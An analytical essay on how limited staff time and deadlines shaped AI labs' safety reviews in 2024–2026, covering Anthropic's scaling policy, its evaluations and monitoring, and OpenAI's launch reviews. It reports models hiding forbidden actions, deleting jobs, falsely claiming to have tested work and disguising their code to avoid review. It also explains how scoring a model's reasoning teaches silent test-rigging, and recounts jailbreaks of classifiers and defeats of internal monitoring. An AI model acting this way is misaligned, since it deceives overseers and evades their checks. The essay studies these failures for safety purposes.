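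Critics who commented on the post doubted the result. One estimated that anyone serious could get a forbidden answer out of any model with about ten hours of work, which would barely delay a weapons project. But the example offered as proof concerned a chemical weapon, and the safeguards then covered only biological ones. A member of the team behind the example replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that their report had led to a fix. The critic who gave the ten-hour estimate also acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had needed many months to produce a universal jailbreak. On these figures, the classifiers made misuse considerably harder, but not prohibitively so.

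### Work that it displaced

Karnofsky's main complaint about strict policies is that they take up the time of the people who care most about safety. Those people often do much of the work an RSP creates, and they risk being "diverted from what should be their top priorities to RSP compliance". He describes this as a danger of any policy that demands a lot of work for a modest benefit, but he does not estimate the hours lost or give examples of displaced projects. Elsewhere he states more definitely that the old policy distorted Anthropic's work on safeguards and risk assessment "on a daily basis".

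Karnofsky also warns of "goodharting", a term from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. People who have to implement a safeguard they think is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. The employers Edelman describes adopted symbolic structures because these protected their freedom to manage, but goodharting could happen even among people who have no such motive and sincerely want to reduce risk.

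His most concrete example is security. He thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity, but much of the effort went into protecting model weights and especially into limiting outbound data. He worries that the company therefore neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all kinds of attack. He still considers the limits on outbound data a reasonable bet, and they had some general benefits. Anthropic said in its announcement of the ASL-3 protections that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data left its systems, which made attacks easier to detect.

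If Karnofsky is right, the case partly contradicts the claim that catastrophic-risk work loses out when duties compete. In the staffing example at the start, that work lost all its hours because it was the only duty without a deadline. At Anthropic, routine security lost out because, unlike the protection of weights, it had no public threshold attached. Staff time seems to go to the task with a date and a public promise behind it, whatever the size of the risk. Putting the protection of weights first may also have done little to reduce catastrophic risk, since a thief can reach the weights through an unpatched laptop as well as through a fast connection. BP had a similar problem when it put its effort into one kind of safety and let another decline.

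More staff would not have enabled Anthropic to meet the higher standards, ASL-4 and ASL-5, in time. People generally understood these to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky sees no way to meet such a standard that quickly without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same. Staff therefore lost the urgency that had driven their work on ASL-3. They could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline was far off. Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable.

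The impossible target also put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the high thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. Extra reviewers would have felt the same pressure, so commercial incentive explains this problem better than a shortage of attention does.

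### Missed and late steps

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortcomings. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some tests of autonomous ability without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In some evaluations it had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It had not designed the tests in one area to show that models were below the threshold by the policy's safety margin, a sixfold difference in scale.

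Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. The missing techniques are the most serious of the four because they can make a model look less capable than it is, and the company began tracking such gaps. It dropped the sixfold margin, saying that nobody could yet measure it reliably, which is a problem of immature science rather than staffing.

The late evaluations led Anthropic to extend the maximum interval between model tests from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and over better methods. Anthropic thus acknowledges in its own policy that one safety duty took staff time from another, and that the duty with the deadline took priority. Both duties were part of catastrophic-risk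 work, so privacy and product law did not cause the conflict. The explanation also suited Anthropic, since it justified a looser rule, and the company could have hired more testers instead. Rushed evaluation was a problem for Anthropic again in 2026.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed a longer lapse. Its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 11 months in exchanges between its models and contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The lapse covered 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

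These were the same safeguards that had taken so much coordinated effort. Plausibly, that effort went into the products customers use, and nobody made sure the filters also covered the contractors' tools. An overworked team could miss such a gap, but so could a well-staffed one that assumed the filters ran everywhere. Since the lapse did not come from a decision to launch something quickly, it is harder to blame on competition than most failures of this kind.

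### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The existing ASL-3 protections remain a commitment. Protection against theft by states, previously part of ASL-4, is now only a recommendation, and the company no longer promises to pause if it cannot keep risks acceptably low.

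The rewrite also removed a threshold for AI systems that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The remaining threshold is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If effective computing scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in the same time.

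Three new measures are supposed to make up for what the policy lost. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making sure models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and does not treat them as binding. The second is a series of Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the danger from all the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. The third is outside review of those reports.

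The reports also take up staff attention. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In-house experts write each report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what it means for the company's models. The officer also interprets the policy, reviews major contracts, receives complaints about violations and oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", though the policy does not specify how many people or hours that requires. Version 3.4 of the policy made the reports slightly easier to write by letting them describe the situation as of up to 30 days before publication, so the writers do not have to add last-minute changes.

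The policy requires outside review only when a model crosses the high threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. Karnofsky gives several reasons for choosing these conditions, including the shortage of qualified reviewers without ties to Anthropic. He adds that an earlier trigger would have been better and that the choice "partly just reflects our time constraints". The people rewriting the policy were short of time, and this weakened an important check on the company.

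Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Its policy page listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current on 2 December. The most important of these changes came in April, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, gained the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers.

Some outside review has already happened voluntarily. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose any removals. The new system is meant to produce public disagreements like this one. They also give outsiders some check on the pressure Karnofsky described, which an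 internal assessor might find hard to resist.

### The first eight months of the roadmap

The roadmap is useful evidence because Anthropic's log of changes records when the company moved people or money from one goal to another, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording. By 19 October 2026 some of the main goals had fared as follows:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
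| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no new goal followed |
| First phase of a study of work under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
| Checks that training and behaviour match Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October |
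| Broad improvement of everyday security | 1 July 2027 | Under way |

The postponement of the study is the clearest case of competing duties. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic delayed it by four and a half months to speed up improvements to everyday security, which it expected to bring a greater safety benefit. This was the "unsexy" work that Karnofsky thought had received too little attention under the old policy, and the correction is what his argument for flexible goals would lead one to expect. But the log also shows that Anthropic, one of the richest companies in the industry, could not or would not staff both projects at once. When the study was finished, Anthropic noted that it had dropped the original plan to concentrate on physical security "in favor of other work".

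Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, but did so less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's principles, because these checks had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. If that is right, the company removed a duplicate check, a kind of safety clutter that organisations rarely manage to remove. But the checks may also have found nothing new because they were not sensitive enough, in which case dropping them saved time but left open whether the data contained conflicts.

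The red-teaming goal suggests that automation could relieve the shortage. Anthropic compared an automated system with the people who had tried to break its biological classifiers for a reward. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took one to two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. So human time may soon stop being the limit on well-defined tasks such as finding jailbreaks, though deciding what to do about the results still takes managers' time.

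### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people outside Anthropic had understood the pause commitment as binding. One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described it that way and told outsiders to hold the company to its thresholds. The critic had also warned them that no company working at Anthropic's speed could keep out state-backed hackers, and says they dismissed the warning. If so, Anthropic had good reason to know that part of its policy was unworkable well before it spent staff time trying to prepare for it.

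Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whom the critic had quoted, replied that the policy had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate question. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages and then uses its right to amend the promise. Karnofsky partly agrees with the critic, saying that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it could not change its commitments, although the policy always allowed for revision.

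He argues in his defence that people should judge a revision by its merits. A binding commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later only if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well enough to choose the right commitment. Otherwise it ties staff to work that no longer makes sense. He also does not think that anyone can change the policy at will, because he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a similar view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company would not keep.

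That defence does not fully address the worry about trust. If a company can revise a promise when it has good reasons, the promise constrains the company only as far as others can tell good reasons from convenient ones. Outsiders see a small part of the evidence, and employees have careers and shares at stake.

### Competition as the better explanation

Karnofsky says the revision was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws. Version 3.4 of the policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, a reason that does not involve staff attention. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

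Each explanation fits a different part of the rewrite. The complaint about misdirected effort is a good reason to replace abstract standards with specific goals, as the roadmap does. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause commitment, since Anthropic could have chosen better safeguards and still promised to wait for them. Karnofsky replies that the threat of a pause itself distorted risk assessment, and that staff could not follow two incompatible plans at once. He also considered keeping the old commitments until Anthropic had to invoke its exception, but rejected this because he expects a long period in which a company can prove neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. More than nine months after the ASL-3 activation, and after a well-funded trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk was high. He thinks pausing alone in such circumstances would look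 alarmist and encourage competitors.

This reasoning depends on the assumption that falling behind is worse than going ahead. Competition therefore explains the loss of the pause commitment better than limited staff attention does. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that it alone is about to build a model above the high threshold. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control.

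### Whether flexible goals are easier to neglect

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, because the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The roadmap has the same problem, since Anthropic sets and grades the goals and can postpone them.

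Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces a report or a roadmap to be good. For that, he relies on people inside each company who take the documents seriously and on outsiders who compare them. He doubts that the threat of a pause ever did much to motivate people. In his experience, they acted because everyone knew that the goal was public and had the leaders' support, and because missing it would bring embarrassment and a poor performance review. He adds that realistic goals may be more motivating, much as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. But he calls it an open question whether the roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

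Williams and Freund propose, as a compromise, that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. The company could still change its plans, but managers could no longer quietly move everyone to a launch. The minimum would also address a gap in both rigid and flexible policies, which specify tasks but not the time people will have for them. However, a company could meet it with junior staff or by counting work that it was doing anyway.

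Events in November 2026 tested the argument about flexibility. Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its RSP, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei made the announcement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that control over a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back".

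Anthropic paused releases nine months after giving up its general commitment to pause, which counts against the prediction that a company without such a commitment would never stop. The executives who chose to pause can also end the pause when they choose. How much time it gives reviewers depends on what else the company does meanwhile. Holding back a general release does not by itself stop Anthropic from training the next model or using it internally, and both also need review.

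## Evaluation and training errors at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports describe how its staff test new models and some of the mistakes they make. According to the documents for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, two models from early 2026, staff repaired some tests in a hurry and found faults in others late. They also discovered that they had accidentally trained several models in a way that can make written reasoning less trustworthy. Anthropic chose what to disclose, so the record is probably incomplete, but the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

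### The release decision for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the steps the RSP then called for. Specialist teams for biology and cyberattacks, and a new team called Takeoff Intel, tested the model for dangerous abilities and summarised their findings in a report. A separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised the report, and staff consulted outside experts on the results. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then read the report and the criticism, and decided to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards. Both have many other duties, and the public card alone is more than 200 pages.

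The teams examined versions of the model from several points in training, including some without safety training, and recorded the highest score that any version reached. Anthropic called the safety evaluation the most comprehensive it had attempted. This amount of testing counts against the simplest form of the dilution claim, but many of the tests now gave the reviewers less information than before.

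### A staff survey in place of benchmarks

Anthropic had built a set of research tasks on which a low score would show that a model was safely below the RSP's entry-level researcher threshold, which was still in force. Opus 4.6 reached most of the cut-off scores, so the tasks could no longer show that it was safely below the threshold. The model had also saturated all of Anthropic's existing tests in cybersecurity, where the RSP set no formal threshold.

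One of the research tasks also shows how much a result can depend on the testers' effort. The model had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speedup would take an expert about eight hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the usual supporting software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version of it. Testers without time to try the experimental version would have placed the model just below the eight-hour mark instead of well above the 40-hour one.

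Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of its own staff. It asked 16 technical employees whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the five who said yes had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The headline result was that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job.

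The follow-up probably corrected real misunderstandings. However, the card records no similar conversations with the 11 who had said no, and some of them might have misunderstood the question in the other direction. Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. Even a unanimous no from 16 people is weak evidence of what technical staff as a whole thought. If 17 per cent of them had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of that group about 5 per cent of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

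A survey takes far less staff time than designing research tasks that last for weeks, which may be part of its appeal. But immature measurement also limited the review, because nobody knew exactly what such tasks should contain. Anthropic wrote that it might build longer tasks, but that it might also have to rely more on expert judgement.

Two months later the company surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says these numbers would probably have fallen after a clarifying conversation, "but we didn't engage in such a dialogue this time." Omitting a step that had changed the result in February looks like dilution, but the step mattered less in the later survey because the entry-level threshold was gone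 and the Responsible Scaling Officer relied mainly on how staff fared with the model in daily work.

### Repairs under time pressure

Anthropic disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could use such access to alter the tests meant to expose it. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with such aims and it had found no sign of them in this one.

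That reasoning is partly circular, because some of the evidence about the model's aims came from evaluations, and the model had helped maintain evaluation software. But outside organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute had also tested the model.

Anthropic also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay compressed, its teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand". This is a direct statement by an AI company that lack of time can weaken its safety tests, and one of the few that do not rely on a former employee's memories. However, the statement includes no example of a test that went wrong because of the hurry, and no suggestion that privacy or legal work had taken up the testers' time. The pressure came from the development schedule, which the company's executives could have changed.

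Time limits also affected one of the biological trials, though here the limits applied to the participants. Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with help from a model, and counted the critical errors in their plans. More errors meant that the model was less dangerous. The groups had different amounts of time:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical errors |
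|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |

Groups make fewer errors when they have more days. Opus 4.6 looks slightly less helpful than its predecessor, but its users had one day less, and Anthropic acknowledged that this might explain some of the difference. The decision did not depend on it, because Anthropic would have become concerned at fewer than 1.8 errors on average, and every group made at least three times that many. Giving every group the same number of days would have mattered a great deal if the results had been closer to that threshold, and it requires planning more than extra staff.

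### How training can spoil written reasoning

Recent models usually write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before giving an answer. People or other AI systems can read it for signs that a model is cheating on a task or planning something its developers would not want. The chain of thought often contains information that the answer does not, though it is not a full record of how the model reached that answer.

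Training can destroy that information. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a program or another AI model scores each attempt, called an episode. Training then makes behaviour that earned high scores more common. Developers who want the reasoning to remain informative try to hide it from the scorer.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task earns 0.6 points on average, while rigging the task's test earns a full point. If the scorer sees only the finished work, a model that writes "I will rig the test" in its reasoning earns as much as one that rigs it without writing anything. Training then encourages cheating but gives the model no reason to leave the plan out of its reasoning, so a monitor can still find it. Now suppose the scorer also reads the reasoning and deducts 0.7 points for an admission. Open cheating earns 0.3 points, less than honest work, but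 silent cheating still earns a full point, so training favours silent cheating. The developers will see fewer admissions and may conclude that the model has become more honest. Rewarding reasoning that sounds careful has a similar effect, because a model can learn to write that way without being more careful.

The harm from showing a model's reasoning to the scorer depends on how the scorer uses it. A program that only checks whether a number is correct will give the same score whatever reasoning the model wrote. An AI scorer told in general terms to judge the quality of the work is more likely to be influenced by the reasoning.

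### The errors in training Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the scoring code access to Mythos Preview's chain of thought during training. The error affected about 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the scorer was an AI model trained to judge quality, so the reasoning probably influenced the scores. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

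It was at least the second independent error of this kind. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research writes in the post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a different fault had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to scoring in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been open to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

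Anthropic does not know how much the larger error changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or at keeping secrets. More generally, the company reported finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not believe these errors posed significant safety risks at this level of ability, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

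The model's system card gives examples from evaluation. A bug limited models to a working memory of 200,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), even when they could handle a million. In a cybersecurity test, the grading software marked some successful attempts as failures. Both faults could make a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic reran the affected research tests for Opus 4.6 and found no reason to change its decisions. But it acknowledged that it had found some oversights late in the evaluation and was not confident it had found them all.

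Anthropic judged that the training error did not pose a significant risk. That is defensible, since its safety argument never assumed that models report their reasoning fully. The argument relied on the more modest claim that if a model needs many steps of reasoning for a complicated plan, most of those steps have to appear in the text. As a check, staff replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model's performance did not suffer, so the exact wording did not contain hidden useful information, at least in mathematics. Anthropic also had evidence from tests of the model's behaviour and from months of experience with earlier models. It rated the overall risk from the model acting on harmful aims as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

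### Mallen's argument about inadequate processes

Mallen is less concerned about the damage to this model than about how the error could happen twice. Mallen argues that after finding the first fault, Anthropic should have changed its procedures to prevent a second. A developer relies on its evaluations to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. If it can't be sure that training went as planned, it doesn't know what the evaluations mean and may become confident without good reason.

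Mallen expects companies to hand more of their development work to AI systems, with human oversight "spread thin" across it. Those systems mostly learn to do well on whatever someone might check, so they may overlook faults that nobody is checking for. Such mistakes would become more frequent just as they became more dangerous. This is a prediction, and Mallen does not say that a lack of human attention caused the errors at Anthropic.

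On the cause, Redwood Research openly speculates. Many groups probably built training tasks in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was directly responsible for checking that all of them had avoided it. Mallen estimates that noticing the fault in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of one person's time, and a reasonably reliable safeguard a couple of person-weeks. The post suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the scorer sees. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random examples include at least one of them is

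1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A sample of 100 examples would almost certainly include a fault that affects 8 per cent of episodes (the chance of missing it is about 1 in 4,000). The earlier fault affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so the same sample would have at most a 1 per cent chance of including it, and an inspector would need about 30,000 examples to have a 95 per cent chance. For rare faults, Mallen instead proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

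If these estimates are about right, Anthropic could easily have spared the staff time but had not assigned anyone to do the work. An extra reviewer with a general brief might have inspected something else. But the estimates rely on hindsight, so they understate the attention needed to avoid errors that nobody has identified yet. Before anyone knew about this fault, staff would have had to guard against many possible ones. If there had been 50 equally plausible faults, each taking two person-weeks to prevent, preventing them all would have taken 100 person-weeks, or about two years of one person's work.

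Priorities explain part of the lapse. Mallen acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely heavily on the chain of thought in its safety argument, and thinks the company is more careful with what it does rely on. The post also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, and partly credits people there who put a lot of effort into it. OpenAI was also racing to release models, so competition alone did not make the error inevitable. But OpenAI is only one point of comparison, and the post does not examine its training code.

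### Where a shortage of attention is visible

Anthropic attributes the training errors to a technical fault and does not describe what the people involved were doing at the time, so a shortage of attention is only an inference. The rest of the April documents contain better evidence because they show people deciding what to leave out.

The clearest example is the monitoring of AI models that work inside the company. An automated monitor checks much of their work and flags about 1 per cent of it. A second filter discards 95 per cent of the flags, and researchers use summaries to choose about 50 records a week to read themselves. In a small test, the filter kept four of five records of simulated misconduct. It also discarded the flags on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks this happened because the filter focuses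 on more dangerous conduct.

The monitor had flagged the deletions, but nobody learned of them through this channel. With more people to read flags, Anthropic could have used a looser filter and would probably have noticed them. Staff attention therefore comes close to meeting the test for a binding constraint, though a better filter might have caught the deletions without extra readers. The limit also falls within catastrophic-risk work. The filter left out ordinary recklessness to save researchers' time for worse things, which is the opposite of the claim that catastrophic risks lose out.

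Anthropic also chooses which known problems to study. When it finds a subtle fault in a model's behaviour, it tries to understand the cause before training the fault away, since a quick fix might only teach the model to pass the relevant test. It spent several months doing this for models' tendency to threaten blackmail in certain test scenarios. It has deliberately left some other problems alone, such as models reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, because it has not analysed them in the same depth. This is a sensible way to ration expert time, and it confirms that there is not enough for everything. Anthropic does not say whether it tried to hire more people for the work.

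### The 24-hour review before internal use

Mythos Preview was also the first model that Anthropic reviewed before letting its own staff use it as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. Staff could start using earlier models this way as soon as a version seemed ready. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview's abilities to hold it back for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They found no sign of coherent harmful aims, and research leaders approved wider internal use on 24 February.

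The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which staff discovered only later, through monitored internal use. Anthropic gives several reasons. The short window encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures. They had not rehearsed the tests on an earlier version, so they had to solve technical problems during the review. Only a small group used the model, so it was tried on fewer kinds of task than it later would be in general use. And the automated tests could not reproduce the long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred.

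More time would have helped with the first two problems and perhaps the third, but not much with the last. Some of the behaviour was also extremely rare. Early versions tried to conceal a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, testers would need a random sample of about 300,000 interactions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A team could not read that many in a week.

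The 24-hour review was added to the process and did not shorten it. Later testing was much longer, and the full assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time. The episode suggests that a new check can be too short to catch the danger it is meant to detect and still produce a recommendation to proceed. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools its staff use.

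### What short windows cost outside testers

Outside evaluators usually have to fit their work into the time a company allows. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, had one week to test Opus 4.6 for dangerous biological abilities. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators' time before a release ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

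A short window mainly keeps evaluators from learning from their mistakes. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. If one cycle of running a test, reading the results and improving it takes two working days, a five-day window allows two cycles and a 20-day window allows ten. Evaluators who stop after two may report that a model lacks an ability when their test failed to bring it out. Charnock and colleagues call this a false negative, and they point out that haste can also produce false positives, since evaluators cannot rerun a test whose alarming result might have been a fluke.

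Longer windows take up the company's staff time, because employees have to supervise the evaluation, answer questions and set up secure access. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack people with experience of such safeguards, and that those who have it may not have time. More outside testing can therefore add to the work of the specialists it is supposed to support. To reduce this work, Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison at each company and common standards that would let the two sides spend less time negotiating terms. Their evidence comes from published evaluation reports, earlier research and conversations with experts, not from a trial comparing short and long windows.

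Longer access can be productive, at least for some tasks. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses unknown to the company. Anthropic has fixed some of them, though it considered none as severe as those it already knew of. The test could last three weeks partly because monitoring runs all the time. An evaluation before a release has to fit the launch schedule, so its length depends at least as much on commercial priorities as on how many employees can supervise it.

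### Whether AI help saves attention

A good test of AI help with evaluation is Simon's condition for a useful computer system, that it should absorb more information than it puts out. The monitor of internal work meets this condition, since it reads far more than any team could and passes on about 50 records a week. For Opus 4.6, staff also tried using Claude to compare models' performance across a set of tests. Claude found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly broken the rules of one task, a problem that people had found in an earlier model only by reading transcripts. Anthropic planned to use Claude more widely for such checks.

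AI help in writing code or documents is less likely to meet the condition. In the February survey, the median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. If that is right and people still review all the work, the reviewers have twice as much to read. They can read faster, accept more of it without reading it, or have another model review it. Anthropic's warning about code that nobody fully understands applies to the second option.

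The Mythos Preview card shows how much checking the model's output can need. An employee asked the model for a technical tutorial and got a long document with interactive figures. Over 38 turns, the employee caught four errors, including a central claim that did not apply to the systems Anthropic used. The employee asked the model twice to check its facts, but errors remained afterwards. In another case, the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations of how a piece of Anthropic's software behaved. The user then asked it to run a simple test, which showed that the second explanation was wrong. Anthropic picked these cases to show the model's weaknesses, so its error rate can't be estimated from them. But several employees had been working full time for months on problems like these.

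By June, Anthropic was reporting more systematically on how far people could trust such work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes sections on the reliability of the alignment assessment and on how well monitors can use the chain of thought, as well as Claude's own review of the assessment. In one example of internal use, the model strengthened an evaluation system in response to a single prompt. The reported failures include cases in which it falsely claimed to have tested work from end to end and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

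The new model's reasoning was also somewhat denser and used more jargon than that of earlier models, so people probably need longer to read the same amount of it. AI could do that reading too, but someone would then have to check its work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to see whether the AI scorers had missed anything important, and found few misses. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not depend on the scorers' ratings. Tens of hours is little time for checking a system that reads hundreds of thousands of transcripts, but Anthropic cannot leave this check to the scorers, so its staff must find the time again for each new model.

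## OpenAI's launch reviews from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's launch reviews changed between 2024 and 2026. Much of the evidence comes from journalists and former staff, and OpenAI has disputed some of it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

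### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into a single week. Executives had already set a launch date in May, and according to the Post's sources, the company invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the team had completed the tests, but conceded that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It published the model's system card in August, about three months after the release.

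The company's own tester largely agreed with the critics about the rush, so this is good evidence that the review was diluted, but much weaker evidence that the lack of time changed the outcome. The system card rated GPT-4o low risk in three of the framework's four categories and medium risk in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release such a model, so another week of testing would probably have led to the same decision. The Post's sources blamed the launch date, which executives could have moved. They did not blame privacy reviews or legal work for taking up the testers' time.

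### The superalignment team's computing power

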